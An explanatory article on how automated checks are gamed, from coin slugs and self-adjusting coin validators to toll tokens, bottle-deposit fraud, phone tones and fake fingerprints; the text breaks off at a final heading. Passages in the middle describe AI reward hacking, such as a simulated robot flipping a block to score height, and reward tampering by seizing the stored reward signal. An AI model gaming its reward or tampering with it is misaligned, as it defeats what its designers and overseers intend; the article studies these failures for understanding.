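# How automated checks are gamed, from vending machines to machine-learning classifiers

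## What it means to game an automated check

An automated check is a machine or program that accepts, rejects, labels or scores an input without a person judging it. Examples include the coin mechanism in a vending machine, a spam filter, a program that marks essays, an image classifier, and the reward function that scores an AI system's behaviour during training. Each measures a few features of its input. Gaming a check means seeking out inputs that have those features but lack what the features are meant to indicate.

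The simplest case is the slug, an object other than a coin that a coin-operated machine accepts as one. In *R v Hands*, an English case of 1887, the defendants put a worthless piece of metal into an "automatic box" that ejected a cigarette when a customer put in a penny and pushed a knob. Lord Coleridge observed that the metal "produced the same effect" as a penny and held that taking the cigarette was larceny (judgment reprinted in Grimmelmann, 2015, *Defrauding a Robot Circa 1887*).

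Modern statutes still emphasize effect. The New York State Senate's *Unlawfully using slugs; definitions of terms* defines a slug as any object that "by virtue of its size, shape or any other quality" can be put into a coin machine as an improper substitute for genuine money. The City of Norfolk's *Making, using, or uttering slugs*, a Nebraska ordinance, uses the phrase "improper but effective substitute". Under that wording, the same washer can be a slug for one machine but not for a stricter one that rejects it.

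### Three criteria and two sets

The owner of a machine that sells a drink for a quarter wants it to accept genuine quarters and nothing else. What the owner of a check wants it to accept is called the intended criterion. But a coin is genuine because a mint issued it, and the machine can measure only the coin's physical properties. The designer therefore writes a rule that the machine can apply, such as a permitted range for diameter, weight and metal. This rule is the written criterion, and each range of measured values that it permits is an acceptance window. Diameter and weight are surface features, measurable properties that usually go with the intended criterion but that an object can have without meeting it. The implemented criterion is what the built system actually accepts, which drifts from the written criterion through manufacturing and wear.

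Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, draw nearly the same distinction for machine learning. Their "ideal specification" is what the designer wants, such as a robot that moves a mug promptly without breaking anything. The "design specification" is the proxy that the designer gives the system, perhaps a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises delay. The "revealed specification" is what the system does once it is in use. The revealed specification matches the implemented criterion for a classifier, but not quite for a robot trained on a reward, because the check is then the reward function rather than the robot's behaviour.

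The intended set, *I*, contains every input that meets the intended criterion, which for the drinks machine means every genuine quarter, however worn. The accepted set, *A*, overlaps with it and contains every input that the check accepts. A false acceptance, such as a slug, is in *A* but not in *I* (*A* ∖ *I*). A false rejection, such as a bent quarter that drops into the return tray, is in *I* but not in *A* (*I* ∖ *A*). A perfect check would make neither mistake, so *A* would equal *I*. If a check gives a score instead of a yes or no, *A* contains the inputs that score high enough to earn the thing at stake.

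If a designer adds another test that every input must pass, *A* can only shrink. The new test removes the slugs that fail it, but also any genuine coins that fail it.

False rejections can do serious harm even when nobody is cheating. Rudner and Toner describe a tool that Amazon developed to rate job applicants' résumés from one to five stars. Amazon wanted strong candidates, but the tool learned from the résumés of people the company had already hired, so it gave high ratings to résumés like theirs. After several months, engineers found that it marked down résumés with wording such as "women's chess club captain". It is unclear how much Amazon used the tool.

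A check can be open to false acceptances for years without anyone knowing. In 1937 Arizona introduced sales-tax tokens, the smallest worth one mill, a tenth of a cent. Only days later, that September, the *Arizona Daily Star* reported, in an article reprinted by Eubank, that the one-mill token worked in ten-cent slot machines. At the lowest payout, three for one, a player came out 29.9 cents ahead. Players had also tried the five-mill token, but it jammed the quarter machines and didn't fit the nickel ones. Slot-machine operators reportedly called the tax commission to ask whether it had designed the token with their machines in mind, which it had not. The ten-cent machines would have accepted a similar disc all along, but the state had now made one widely available.

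### Slugs and the slug rejector

Coin checks began by testing a single surface feature. Atlas Obscura's *The History of Vending Machines Goes Back to the 1st Century* describes a holy water dispenser by Heron, who died around 70 AD. The weight of a worshipper's token pressed on a lever and opened a small door, which closed when the token fell away. If only weight moved the lever, any object of similar weight that fitted the opening would also have worked.

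Coin-operated selling became a business in the 1880s, and people used slugs from the start. The American Oil & Gas Historical Society's *Drop the coin in the slot* quotes a trade paper of 1915 on an early unattended petrol pump in a midwestern city, which took in about $2 of real money and $37 in lead slugs, buttons and counterfeits for its first 500 gallons. By face value, about 95 per cent of what the pump accepted was false. The figures are trade gossip about an unnamed city, and their total is well below the price of 500 gallons at the 1913 rate of about 22 cents a gallon, so they are better evidence of the trade's opinion of such pumps than of the exact rate of cheating.

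Makers responded by tightening the limits, and cheats adapted. The Greymouth Evening Star's *Fraud Disc Factory* (1931) reported from London on a new type of machine, adjusted so finely that it accepted only a shilling or a sixpence, so filed halfpennies and foreign coins no longer worked. Counterfeiters then began making discs of the right size and weight, which a machine company official who had examples called "very cleverly made". A shopkeeper in Islington lost £4 worth of cigarettes to the discs in one night.

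The slug rejector of the 1930s went further by putting an object through several different physical tests in succession. *Coin Selector* (Gottfried, 1937), a patent filed in 1934, describes magnets and separate tests of weight, diameter, thickness and hardness as already common practice. It also notes that a newer kind of machine, which sorted coins by electrical conductivity alone, could not reject a slug that matched a genuine coin electrically but was "defective in some other respect". John Gottfried's own device added a check on size, weight, hardness and surface to the magnetic and electrical ones.

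Flesher (2023), in *Invention of the Slug Rejector Spreads Use of Vending Machines*, traces research on slug rejectors to gambling machines, whose customers cheated enough to make it worthwhile. According to the Supreme Court of Missouri's *National Rejectors, Inc. v. Trieman* (1966), National Slug Rejectors started in 1935, grew from 25 employees in 1938 to 800 in 1956, and was for years practically the only supplier of coin-handling devices to the vending trade. Sales through American vending machines rose from $600 million in 1946 to $2.5 billion in 1960. NAMA, the vending industry's trade association, credits the rejector with making large-scale machine retailing possible. Flesher agrees that the rejector was important but also points to post-war factory managers, who found that snack machines kept workers content. The rejector therefore seems to have been necessary for the boom but not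 its only cause.

In the Las Vegas Sun's *Slugs Bad Business* (1965), telephone executive Gil Thomas complained that the coin checker in his pay phones often stopped iron washers, but that slugs of copper and other materials got through every week. He hoped for a new telephone that would accept only what was "100 per cent American and authentic", though he was not sure how it worked. That was the intended criterion, but the new telephone, like the old one, would have to rely on something it could measure.

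### What does not count as gaming

A false acceptance may be an ordinary error. The Missouri court recorded complaints to National that its three-coin rejector accepted smaller coins as quarters. A customer who accidentally used a smaller coin and got a quarter's worth of goods was not gaming the machine, but one who noticed the error and came back with a pocketful of smaller coins was. The machine makes the same error in both cases, but the criminal law distinguishes them by state of mind. The offence in the New York State Senate's *Unlawfully using slugs in the second degree* requires "intent to defraud".

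Gaming a check doesn't require intent, since an optimisation process can, without any motive, find inputs that the check wrongly accepts. Like a customer cheating a vending machine, the process tries inputs and keeps the ones that pass. An error rate measured on everyday inputs doesn't apply to this kind of search, because it is an average over what people happen to put in, and a searcher chooses inputs differently. For example, a machine that wrongly accepts one kind of object in ten thousand will be wrong nearly every time once people know which kind it is.

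Machine-learning researchers make a similar distinction. CSET, the Georgetown research centre that published Rudner and Toner's brief, gives an example of ordinary error in a companion brief. A classifier that has seen only cats and dogs cannot recognise a fish, even if nobody chose the fish to cause trouble. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a survey of research problems, lists adversarial events alongside extreme and unusual ones as things a robust system must withstand.

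Breaking the machine open is different from fooling its coin test. When coin-operated petrol pumps were new, *Scientific American* warned that one holding fifty or a hundred half-dollars would be "a magnet for thieves". Such a thief takes the money without submitting anything to the coin test, so a better test would not stop him. The counterpart in AI is reward tampering, in which a system alters the reward signal itself, for instance by taking over the computer that stores it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats tampering as part of the wider problem of specification gaming, and shows why it can be hard to tell what counts as tampering. A system that directs traffic could satisfy its users by giving good directions, or it could nudge them towards destinations that are easier to reach, which changes the very preferences it is supposed to satisfy.

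Honest improvement can look like gaming from outside, because it too responds to the check. Krakovna and colleagues compare a student who learns the material for a homework assignment with one who copies the answers. Both get the mark, but only the first has the knowledge it is meant to measure. A surprising solution may be either honest or gamed. In its second game against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that astonished experts and helped it to win, which was what its designers wanted. An input games the check if it passes without meeting the intended criterion, so identifying gaming depends on how well the check's owner can state that criterion. Krakovna and colleagues concede that unexpected solutions lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to divide the good from the bad.

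### The same gap in machine learning

Three terms from the study of AI and of measurement describe versions of this problem. An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Someone might alter a photograph of a cat too slightly for a viewer to notice, but enough to make a classifier label it a dog.

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. When the objective is a training reward, researchers also call it reward hacking. Krakovna and colleagues describe an experiment in which a simulated robot was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of stacking the blocks, the robot raised that face by flipping the red block upside down.

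Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people make it a target. Rudner and Toner give an example, though they do not use the name. A captive dolphin in Mississippi, which earned fish for bringing litter to its handler, hoarded the litter and tore off small pieces to hand in one at a time. The number of pieces no longer showed how much litter the dolphin had cleared.

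The table sets five checks side by side.

| Check | What is wanted | What is measured | What passes wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin validator | A genuine coin of the right value | Size, weight, metal | A slug that matches the coin on those properties |
| Spam filter | Mail that the recipient would want | Wording, links, details of the sender | An unwanted advertisement that resembles ordinary mail |
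| Essay grader | A well-argued essay | Length, vocabulary, sentence structure | Fluent nonsense |
| Image classifier | The right label for what the picture shows | Pixel patterns that went with each label in training | An altered picture that gets the wrong label |
| Reward function (block stacking) | The red block on top of the blue one | Height of the red block's bottom face | A red block turned upside down |

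### The order of work

People who build or evaluate a check can work in the same order. They first decide what to measure and how wide a range to accept for each measurement, based on how harmful a false acceptance or a false rejection would be. They then search for false acceptances before customers find them. Rudner and Toner propose two questions for any use of machine learning, which would also have been worth asking about the petrol pump: what objective have its designers specified, and what perverse behaviour could optimising for it encourage?

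After a check wrongly passes something, the next step is to find the fault. In the flipped-block case, the fault was in the written criterion, which mentioned only height. Krakovna and colleagues note that a fuller version would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. In the case of National's quarters, the fault was more likely in the mechanism, since nobody would write a rule that counted a smaller coin as a quarter. Other faults arise because the owner never decided what to accept. People disagree about whether a machine that follows its rule exactly has made a mistake.

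Locating the fault narrows the choice of remedy, which must then be tested. Fred Melvin, who worked on National's engineering staff while secretly planning a rival firm, designed a part with three coin cradles instead of two, to stop the smaller coins. A colleague built a model and the group fitted it into one of National's machines, where, in the court's words, it "appeared to work satisfactorily". As far as the judgment records, they were testing it against a fault they already knew about. An adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it, is a harder test. London's counterfeiters had carried out such an attack on the finely adjusted machines of 1931, and the shopkeepers bore the losses.

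## How coin validators set limits between coins and slugs

An electronic coin validator uses coils and a microprocessor to do the job of a slug rejector. Bob Dobbins and Jeffrey Vaks describe one for the company Mars in *Method and Apparatus for Improved Coin, Bill and Other Currency Acceptance*, a Canadian patent from an international filing of October 1991. They explain how earlier Mars machines came to accept slugs and what they changed in response. Much of their reasoning applies to any check that compares measurements with limits.

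### Turning a coin into a number

Inside the validator, a coin rolls down a track between two sets of coils. Each set is part of an oscillator, a circuit whose signal has a steady frequency when no coin is near. A passing metal object changes the signal's frequency and strength by amounts that depend on the object's size and metal. One sensor tests diameter and material, and another tests thickness. A third sensor, past the gate that separates accepted coins from refused ones, controls the credit and catches customers who lower a coin in on a string.

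The microprocessor samples the frequency repeatedly as the coin goes by and finds the largest difference from the idle frequency, *f*₀. It then divides that difference by the idle frequency:

*F* = Δ*f* / *f*₀, where Δ*f* is the largest value of |*f* − *f*₀| while the coin passes.

If the idle frequency were 1,000 kHz and a coin shifted it by at most 50 kHz, *F* would be 0.05. Dividing by the idle frequency makes the reading depend less on the state of the machine. If heat raised every frequency by 2 per cent, Δ*f* and *f*₀ would both rise by 2 per cent and *F* would stay the same.

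Careless rounding can discard differences that the sensor has measured. Earlier Mars validators multiplied *F* by 256 and dropped the fraction so that a cheap processor could work in whole numbers. At an idle frequency of 1,024 kHz, shifts of 4, 5, 6 and 7 kHz all came out as 1, so the machine treated objects as identical even though their sensor readings differed. Dropping fractions also left the centre of the acceptance window off by half a unit. Widening the window by one unit each way compensated for this but let in more counterfeits. Dobbins and Vaks changed the scale so that each of these shifts kept its own value, and rounded to the nearest whole number. The fault was in the implemented criterion, so improving the written one would not have fixed it.

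Cheap modern coin acceptors work similarly. Hackaday reported on a teardown of a $20 model that uses two optical sensors to time the coin and find its diameter, and a pair of coils to sense its metal.

### Choosing where the window lies

An acceptance window needs some width because genuine coins wear and bend, and because temperature and humidity affect the machine. Its width depends on which coins the designer samples. The owner of the $20 acceptor programs it to accept a new coin by inserting a sample several times. A commenter on Hackaday's report suspected that 20 coins in various states of wear would work better than one coin inserted 20 times. That seems right, since repeated passes of one coin capture the variation in the machine's readings but not the differences between coins.

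A narrower window makes a validator less likely to accept a slug but more likely to reject a genuine coin. Earlier Mars validators stored a wide and a narrow pair of limits, and the owner could switch between them based on experience. The narrow pair gave very good protection against slugs, but validators using it tended to reject worn or damaged coins.

Suppose, for example, that readings from genuine quarters average 0, readings from a certain slug average 5, and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. A window from −3 to 3 would reject the 0.27 per cent of genuine coins that read more than three standard deviations from their average, and accept the 2.3 per cent of slugs that read at least two standard deviations below theirs. The positions in this example come from a diagram in the patent, but the spread is an assumption.

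Suppose the window moves one unit away from the slug, so that it runs from −4 to 2. The share of genuine coins refused rises from about 0.27 to 2.28 per cent, and the share of slugs admitted falls from about 2.28 to 0.135 per cent. The window is as wide as before, so the drop in admitted slugs comes entirely from knowing on which side the slug lies. Against a slug that averaged −5, the same move would let more slugs through.

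These rates apply to single insertions. A refused slug drops into the return tray, and the user can insert it again. If the readings vary independently between insertions, a slug that passes 2.3 per cent of the time has about an even chance of getting through within 30 tries. Someone testing a validator should therefore report the number of attempts and successes for each object.

The best place for the upper limit depends on what each mistake costs and how common slugs are. In this example, a reading of 2.5 is equally likely to come from a given coin or a given slug, and the limit that keeps the expected cost lowest is

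2.5 + (1/5) ln *R*,

where *R* is the cost of refusing a coin times the share of coins among inserted objects, divided by the cost of admitting a slug times the share of slugs. With equal costs and one slug in every hundred objects, the limit comes to about 3.4. If admitting a slug costs ten times as much as refusing a coin, it falls to about 3.0. With equal costs and as many slugs as coins, it's 2.5.

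The chance that an accepted object is a slug also depends on the share of slugs among inserted objects, even when the machine and its window stay the same. With the window from −3 to 3, about one accepted object in 4,300 is a slug if slugs make up 1 per cent of inserted objects. The figure rises to one in 45 if they make up half, and to nearly one in three if they make up 95 per cent.

When one in every hundred objects inserted is a slug, about a fifth of the objects the machine refuses are genuine coins. After the move to the window from −4 to 2, the proportion rises to about 70 per cent, so an owner who counted refusals as attempted fraud would mostly be counting honest customers.

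### From a box to a cluster

A validator that takes three measurements can set an accepted range for each and accept only objects that fall within all three. If each measurement is an axis, the three ranges form a box, and the machine accepts any object whose measurements fall inside it.

Dobbins and Vaks compared a large set of American quarters with a large set of a foreign coin that people often used as a slug. The two sets overlapped so much on the material test that no practical change to the limits would have kept out the foreign coin without also refusing the vast majority of quarters. They overlapped very little in thickness and diameter, so the protection had to come from those two tests.

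A further measurement helps only to the extent that it adds new information. In the illustrative example, suppose a second measurement has the same window as the first, from −3 to 3, and the same averages, 0 for coins and 5 for slugs. If an object's two readings vary independently, a slug passes both tests with probability 0.02275², or about once in 1,900 attempts, while refusals of genuine coins double to 0.54 per cent. If the second reading always repeats the first, 2.3 per cent of slugs still pass. Correlation measures how closely two readings move together, from 0 for no linear relation to 1 for a perfect one. At a correlation of 0.9, 1.3 per cent of slugs pass, about 25 times the figure obtained by multiplying the two rates.

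Dobbins and Vaks warn that real measurements are generally not independent. A slug that is close to a genuine coin in thickness may be much more likely to be close in diameter too.

Correlation among genuine coins, on the other hand, can help the designer. Suppose that their two readings have a correlation of 0.9, perhaps because wear lowers both. A coin that reads −2 on both tests is then an ordinary worn coin. An object that reads 2 on one and −2 on the other is very unlikely to be genuine, although each reading is well inside its window. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a pair of readings (*x*, *y*) lies from the average once correlation *r* is taken into account:

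*d*² = (*x*² − 2*rxy* + *y*²) / (1 − *r*²).

It comes to about 2.1 for the worn coin and 8.9 for the odd object. The box accepts both.

Dobbins and Vaks replaced the box with a cluster, a list of the combinations of readings that the machine will accept. They built it from measurements of genuine coins rather than from a distance formula. They ran a large number of coins through a coin mechanism and plotted each as a point in three dimensions. The points for each denomination formed a cluster around their average. They then enlarged the cluster by allowing its centre to move slightly. They typically needed a tolerance of one unit in either direction to keep the machine accepting more than 90 per cent of genuine coins.

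Next they plotted known slugs in the same space and cut away the part of the coin cluster that overlapped a slug's cluster. In a sister patent from the same filing, Dobbins and Vaks (1998) claim this step separately, as the removal of points that match counterfeit data. The cut rejects few genuine coins because most of the counterfeits that had got into the old box lay near its outer surface, where genuine readings were rare.

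The validator tries one denomination at a time. It subtracts that denomination's average from the coin's readings and checks each difference against an upper and a lower limit, much as the old box did. If the coin passes, the validator looks up the exact combination of readings in a table and accepts the coin only if the combination is there. Otherwise it tries the next denomination. The table fits in a small memory because the readings are whole numbers and the clusters for different coins are similar in shape.

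The patent includes histograms of the two sets of coins to support the case for clusters. It doesn't give the number of slugs admitted before and after the change, so it is hard to judge how much the change helped. The cut also requires samples of the slug, so a new slug that falls in an uncut part of the cluster will pass until someone measures it and updates the table.

### How slugs drag a self-adjusting window

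A fixed window of accepted readings goes out of date as the machine changes. In *Self Tuning Coin Recognition System*, Heiman (1987) explained that most electronic validators needed tuning in the factory because their components varied slightly. The readings then shifted as the components aged and as temperature and humidity changed. Sending someone to retune a machine was expensive and helped only for a while.

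Heiman's validator set its own limits. In the factory, a worker inserted a set number of good coins, and the validator placed its limits around a statistic such as their average reading. In service, it updated the average after each coin it accepted, using only the most recent accepted coins, so that the limits followed any drift in its readings.

A validator that centres its acceptance window on the average reading of everything it has accepted treats all of it as genuine. When a slug gets through, the owner loses a drink, and the slug's reading also enters the average and moves the window slightly towards the readings of similar slugs. Dobbins and Vaks report that people had used slugs to shift the window on earlier validators. Some of these slugs gave readings just inside the edge of the window, and inserting them repeatedly moved the centre towards those readings.

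In the example, the window is six units wide and its centre starts at 0. The table gives the error rates as the centre moves towards 5, the slugs' average.

| Centre of window | Window | Genuine coins refused | Slugs admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 to 3 | 0.27% | 2.3% |
| 1 | −2 to 4 | 2.3% | 16% |
| 2 | −1 to 5 | 16% | 50% |
| 3 | 0 to 6 | 50% | 84% |
| 5 | 2 to 8 | 98% | 99.7% |

The centre moves slowly at first because the machine accepts few slugs. As the centre moves, the machine accepts more slugs and rejects more of the genuine coins that would have pulled it back, until it accepts the slug and rejects the quarter.

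Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how fast this can happen in a detector of the same form, which accepts anything within a fixed radius of a moving average. In the worst case they considered, an attacker supplies every input and places each one at the edge. If the average always covers *n* inputs, *i* attacking inputs move the centre by *i*/*n* radii. If it starts with *n* inputs and keeps every new one, they move the centre by at most ln(1 + *i*/*n*) radii. In the coin example, moving the centre from 0 to 5 would take about 1.7*n* slugs if the average covers a fixed number of inputs, and at least 4.3*n* if it keeps them all. But a validator that kept every input would respond less and less to heat and wear, which were the reasons for letting the window move.

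Honest inputs also limit how far an attacker can shift the window. Kloft and Laskov show that if the attacker supplies a fraction *v* of the inputs, the expected shift never exceeds *v*/(1 − *v*) radii. By that formula, slugs would have to make up 40 per cent of the inputs to move the centre of the coin window to 2, where half of them pass. The formula assumes that the detector keeps accepting every honest input. A drifting coin window rejects some of them, so a smaller share of slugs would be enough. The window is still harder to shift on a busy machine than on a quiet one, where a cheat may be the only customer for an hour.

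### The near-miss zone and the cheat flag

Dobbins and Vaks's anti-cheat method uses slugs that narrowly fail. In the example, a slug reads between 3 and 4, just outside the window, 13.6 per cent of the time, six times as often as it passes. The patent calls this range the "near miss" area.

When the validator rejects an object whose reading lies in that range, it moves the centre of the window a set distance away from the slug, from 0 to −1 in the example. (Another version keeps the centre and lowers the upper limit from 3 to 2.) The validator also sets a cheat flag and resets a counter to zero. While the flag is set, further bad objects do not move the window again, though another near miss can reset the counter. Each accepted coin of the same denomination adds one to the counter. When the counter reaches a threshold, the validator clears the flag and restores the original window.

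On the example's figures, someone who keeps inserting the slug has about an 86 per cent chance of setting the flag before one is accepted. After that, each attempt has a 0.13 per cent chance of success instead of 2.3 per cent. The flag has little effect on honest customers. About one genuine coin in 760 sets it by accident, and if the threshold is ten coins, each false alarm causes about 0.2 extra refusals before the window moves back.

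The method has gaps. The validator treats every accepted object as a valid coin, so a slug that gets through in the strict state also helps to end that state. A slug whose readings all fell inside the window would never produce a near miss.

Dobbins and Vaks added a rule that an accepted coin counts towards re-centring the window only if its reading lies within a small distance of the centre. The validator adds up these small deviations, with those above and below the centre cancelling out, and moves the centre by one fixed step when the total passes a limit in either direction. If the maximum distance from the centre were 1 in the example, about 68 per cent of genuine coins would count towards re-centring, against about three in every 100,000 slugs inserted.

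According to Dobbins and Vaks, this protection lets the owner use a wider window and so refuse fewer genuine coins. The price is that the centre responds slowly to a sudden change in the machine, since many genuine readings then fall outside the small distance and no longer count. They dealt with sudden changes in the idle frequency by calculating the reading as

*F* = Δ*f* × *E*(*f*₀) / *f*₀,

where *E*(*f*₀) is a running average of the idle frequency that gives older values less and less weight. If the idle frequency jumps, the average lags behind it, and the ratio partly cancels the resulting change in Δ*f*. As the average catches up, the ratio returns to 1, which gives the window time to follow.

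The re-centring rule depends on slugs "almost in all cases" reading further from the centre than the small distance allows, a claim for which the patent gives no figures. The claim is plausible for the slugs that had caused the trouble, since they passed only at the edge of the accepted range. But a slug that closely matched a coin on every measurement would count towards re-centring just as a real coin would, and the validator would need to measure something else to reject it.

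A classifier that keeps learning from what it accepts can be poisoned in the same way. In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) gradually shifted a user's stored face template towards an impostor by exploiting the system's practice of adding images it had accepted. In *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) manipulated image classifiers that adapt to unlabelled inputs while in use. The poisoned face template was harder to notice than a dragged coin window, which refuses genuine coins, because it accepted both the impostor and the rightful user and hardly changed the system's error rates.

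## Copies, reused items and stand-ins that pass physical checks

Better measurement lets a vending machine reject objects that differ from a coin in some property the machine can sense, but doesn't stop a customer from pulling a real coin back out on a string. Designers of checks on objects, signals or bodies therefore have to plan for copies of the right object, reuse of the right object, signals from the wrong sender, and imitations of a living person.

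### Look-alikes and the Connecticut token

In October 1982 Connecticut began selling a 17½-cent token for the automatic toll booths on its turnpike. New York's 75-cent subway token was almost exactly the same size and shape, and the subway's turnstiles accepted both. According to TIME's *Slugging the subways*, one firm had made both tokens, and officials in Connecticut and New York had not consulted each other. The Christian Science Monitor's *New York City's 'Case of the Counterfeit Tokens'* (1982) reported that the tokens differed in size by five thousandths of an inch and that token sales boomed at the toll booths once the news got out.

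New York's turnstiles were meant to check that riders had paid the fare, but they seem to have checked mainly the size of the token. Foreign coins had been getting through for years. WNYC's *Object # 2* (2012), a short history of the token, cites the activist Abbie Hoffman, who claimed in *Steal This Book* that a Jamaican halfpenny, a Bahamian penny and an Australian shilling would work in about 80 per cent of turnstiles, although they were 12 to 15 thousandths of an inch smaller than a token. Hoffman was encouraging people to cheat, and his figure isn't a test result. If it is even roughly right, most turnstiles tolerated differences more than twice as large as the difference between the two tokens.

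Adjusting the turnstiles had worked before. When New York introduced its first token in July 1953, riders found within a day or so that toy dimes would open the turnstiles. By the next afternoon, the transit authority's general manager had found settings that rejected them. Keeping out the Connecticut token, however, would have required every turnstile in the city to keep its size limit accurate to within a few thousandths of an inch.

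TIME reported that the subway was already losing up to $1 million a year to foreign coins, slugs and other objects. Over the next three years the transit authority collected more than two million Connecticut tokens, and it eventually got 17.5 cents back for each. According to *New York City Subway Tokens*, the fare was 75 cents, rising to 90 cents in January 1984. If all those riders would otherwise have paid, two million tokens cost the authority between $1.15 million and $1.45 million, or roughly $380,000 to $480,000 a year. That may be less than it was already losing to the other objects.

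Connecticut offered to coat its ten million tokens with a nickel alloy if New York would fit magnets in its turnstiles to reject them. It also agreed to change the size of its token, then backed out. New York had still not solved the problem in 1985, when Connecticut abolished the turnpike tolls after a bad crash at a toll plaza and a public campaign against them. This stopped the supply of look-alike tokens and ended the dispute.

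New York then changed its own token. The 1986 version had a magnetic steel centre. Robert Del Bango of the New York Transit Museum told WNYC that the 1995 version used alloys with "distinctive magnetic characteristics", which ended the use of Jamaican halfpennies. WNYC calls the 1995 token counterfeit-proof but doesn't report how many slugs were used before and after its introduction.

Connecticut's plan would have put a mark on one known slug, so it would have worked only against that slug. A mark on the genuine token lets a turnstile reject anything without it, including objects nobody has tried yet. But marking every genuine token is expensive, as New York minted 90 million of the steel-centred tokens. It is also possible only for an operator that issues its own tokens, so a vending company that takes quarters can't do it.

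A look-alike can pass any check that relies only on surface features it shares with the genuine item. Connecticut's token also worked in some video arcades, where Pac-Man players got a quarter's worth of play for 17½ cents. A spokesman for the state's transportation department blamed the mint for the mix-up, but conceded that the state should have compared sizes before it sold any tokens. Arizona's sales-tax tokens had caused similar trouble in 1937. Designers of coin and token checks should compare the genuine item with every cheap coin and token circulating nearby, and do so again when someone issues a new one.

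### Genuine items used twice

A coin on a string is a real coin, so it passes a coin test. The machine's owner also wants to keep the coin, but a machine that checks only what the object is will give credit for the same coin repeatedly. The Mars validator dealt with this by placing the sensor that controls the credit beyond the gate.

New York's turnstiles recognised a token before collecting it. The token rested on a lever in the slot until the passenger had gone through. The Press' *Opportunists* (1983) reported that youths were sucking tokens out of the slots and reselling them. One clerk sprinkled chilli powder into a slot, but the children came back with a bucket of water. Police said the youths earned up to $100 a day, which would take more than 130 tokens even at the full price of 75 cents.

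German bottle-deposit machines prevent reuse by crushing each bottle after recognising it. Oddity Central's *German Man Cheats Recycling Machine Out of Over $47,000* describes a drinks seller in Cologne who altered the machine in his shop's basement so that it credited a bottle without destroying it. He put one bottle through 177,451 times, collecting 25 cents each time and €44,362.75 in total. At ten seconds each time, this would have taken nearly 500 hours. The company that runs the deposit system noticed nothing until a detective received an anonymous tip. The court sentenced the seller to ten months in prison.

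The Local reported a larger case in Bochum, where a shop manager stood trial on charges of altering two machines so they did not crush bottles. The alleged fraud came to €1.2 million, or 4.8 million returns at 25 cents each.

One way to tell gaming from tampering is whether an unaltered machine of the same model would accept the same input. An unaltered machine can accept a coin on a string, so that trick is gaming. The drinks seller was tampering, because an unaltered machine would have paid 25 cents for the Cologne bottle once and shredded it.

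The machine was only the first check, however. The second was on shopkeepers' claims for their money back, which relied on data stored by their machines. That data was usually a sign that customers had returned bottles, but the Cologne seller gamed the check by tampering with his machine to produce the data without the bottles. Payers could compare each claim with something harder for a shopkeeper to fake, such as the weight of crushed plastic leaving the shop. At 25 grams a bottle, the plastic missing in Cologne would have weighed more than four tonnes.

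Some deposit machines print a receipt that the customer takes to the till, and this receipt can also be copied. *Vulnerability in Reverse Vending Machines*, a February 2022 announcement by the Viennese security research centre SBA Research, reports that the centre's staff redeemed fraudulent receipts in a local supermarket. The shop meant to pay for bottles that its own machines had taken in, but its till accepted receipts that the researchers had manipulated with ordinary office equipment. The researchers thought whole supermarket chains were likely to be vulnerable. However, they describe a test in only one shop and don't say how many attempts they made, so the test shows that the fraud was possible but not how often it would have succeeded.

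SBA Research also said that in a sound receipt system, the till must confirm that one of the store's own machines issued the receipt (authenticity), that nobody has altered it (integrity), and that nobody has already redeemed it, which the till could check in a central register. Newer deposit machines that classify containers by shape, material and weight don't help with this, because the till handles only the receipt. A register wouldn't have exposed the Cologne seller either, since each of his 177,451 credits came from a real machine and he claimed each one once. The manufacturer offered a fix for newer models, but supermarkets with older machines might have to replace them.

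### Tones that telephone exchanges took as commands

Telephone exchanges used to send each other commands over the same lines that carried callers' voices. According to Wikipedia's *2600 hertz*, AT&T marked an idle long-distance line by putting a 2600 Hz tone on it and removed the tone when a call was ready to use it. Silence couldn't mark an idle line because callers also pause during calls.

The exchange at the far end of the line relied on a tone alone to detect what the other exchange was doing. A caller who produced the tone during a call, with a whistle or an electronic device called a blue box, made the far exchange treat the line as idle. When the tone stopped, the exchange responded as if a new call were starting and waited for dialled digits. Toll fraudsters used this to make calls without paying.

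A 2600 Hz tone from a caller is physically the same as one from the network, and the exchange could not sense where a tone came from, so measuring the frequency more precisely would not have helped.

The check also sometimes failed by accident when a caller's voice hit the signalling frequency, a fault that engineers called talk-off. Cable television companies had similar trouble when they used telephone dialling tones to switch between programme feeds, because a character dialling a telephone on screen could cut viewers off. Accidents like these matter to builders because they show that someone could trigger the same command on purpose.

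The lasting remedy was to move the commands to a separate channel that callers couldn't reach, and blue boxes were of limited use by the 1980s. Fraud may not have been the main reason for the change. *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling* (1978), a Bell Labs history of the new system, cites the limitations of the older systems and the need for faster signalling and much more capacity. The change still worked against fraud because callers could no longer supply the commands, so the exchange didn't have to get better at recognising tones.

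### Gelatine fingers

A fingerprint reader is meant to establish that an authorised person is present, but it senses the pattern of ridges on whatever touches it. Matsumoto, Matsumoto and colleagues (2002), in *Impact of Artificial "Gummy" Fingers on Fingerprint Systems*, tested readers with gelatine casts of fingers. Down To Earth's *Fallible Detective* (2002) reported hundreds of trials by five people on 11 devices. A press report carried by the mailing list Information Security News said that the casts, made with about $10 worth of ingredients, had defeated 11 commercial readers.

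In the same report, Vance Bjorn, chief technology officer of the fingerprint company Digital Persona, replied that this was no great surprise. He said the process was fairly elaborate and had worked in a laboratory, and that manufacturers had plenty of countermeasures available. But Matsumoto and colleagues noted that test results against artificial fingers were rarely made public, and that countermeasures such as "live and well" detection had appeared only in patents. Customers therefore had little way of knowing whether a reader contained any of them.

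These were 2002 readers, so the result can't be assumed to apply to the sensor in a current phone. The idea of liveness detection, testing whether the input comes from a living person who is present, has lasted. It adds another measurement to the check, but a stand-in may be able to reproduce that too.

### Faces that pass for older ones

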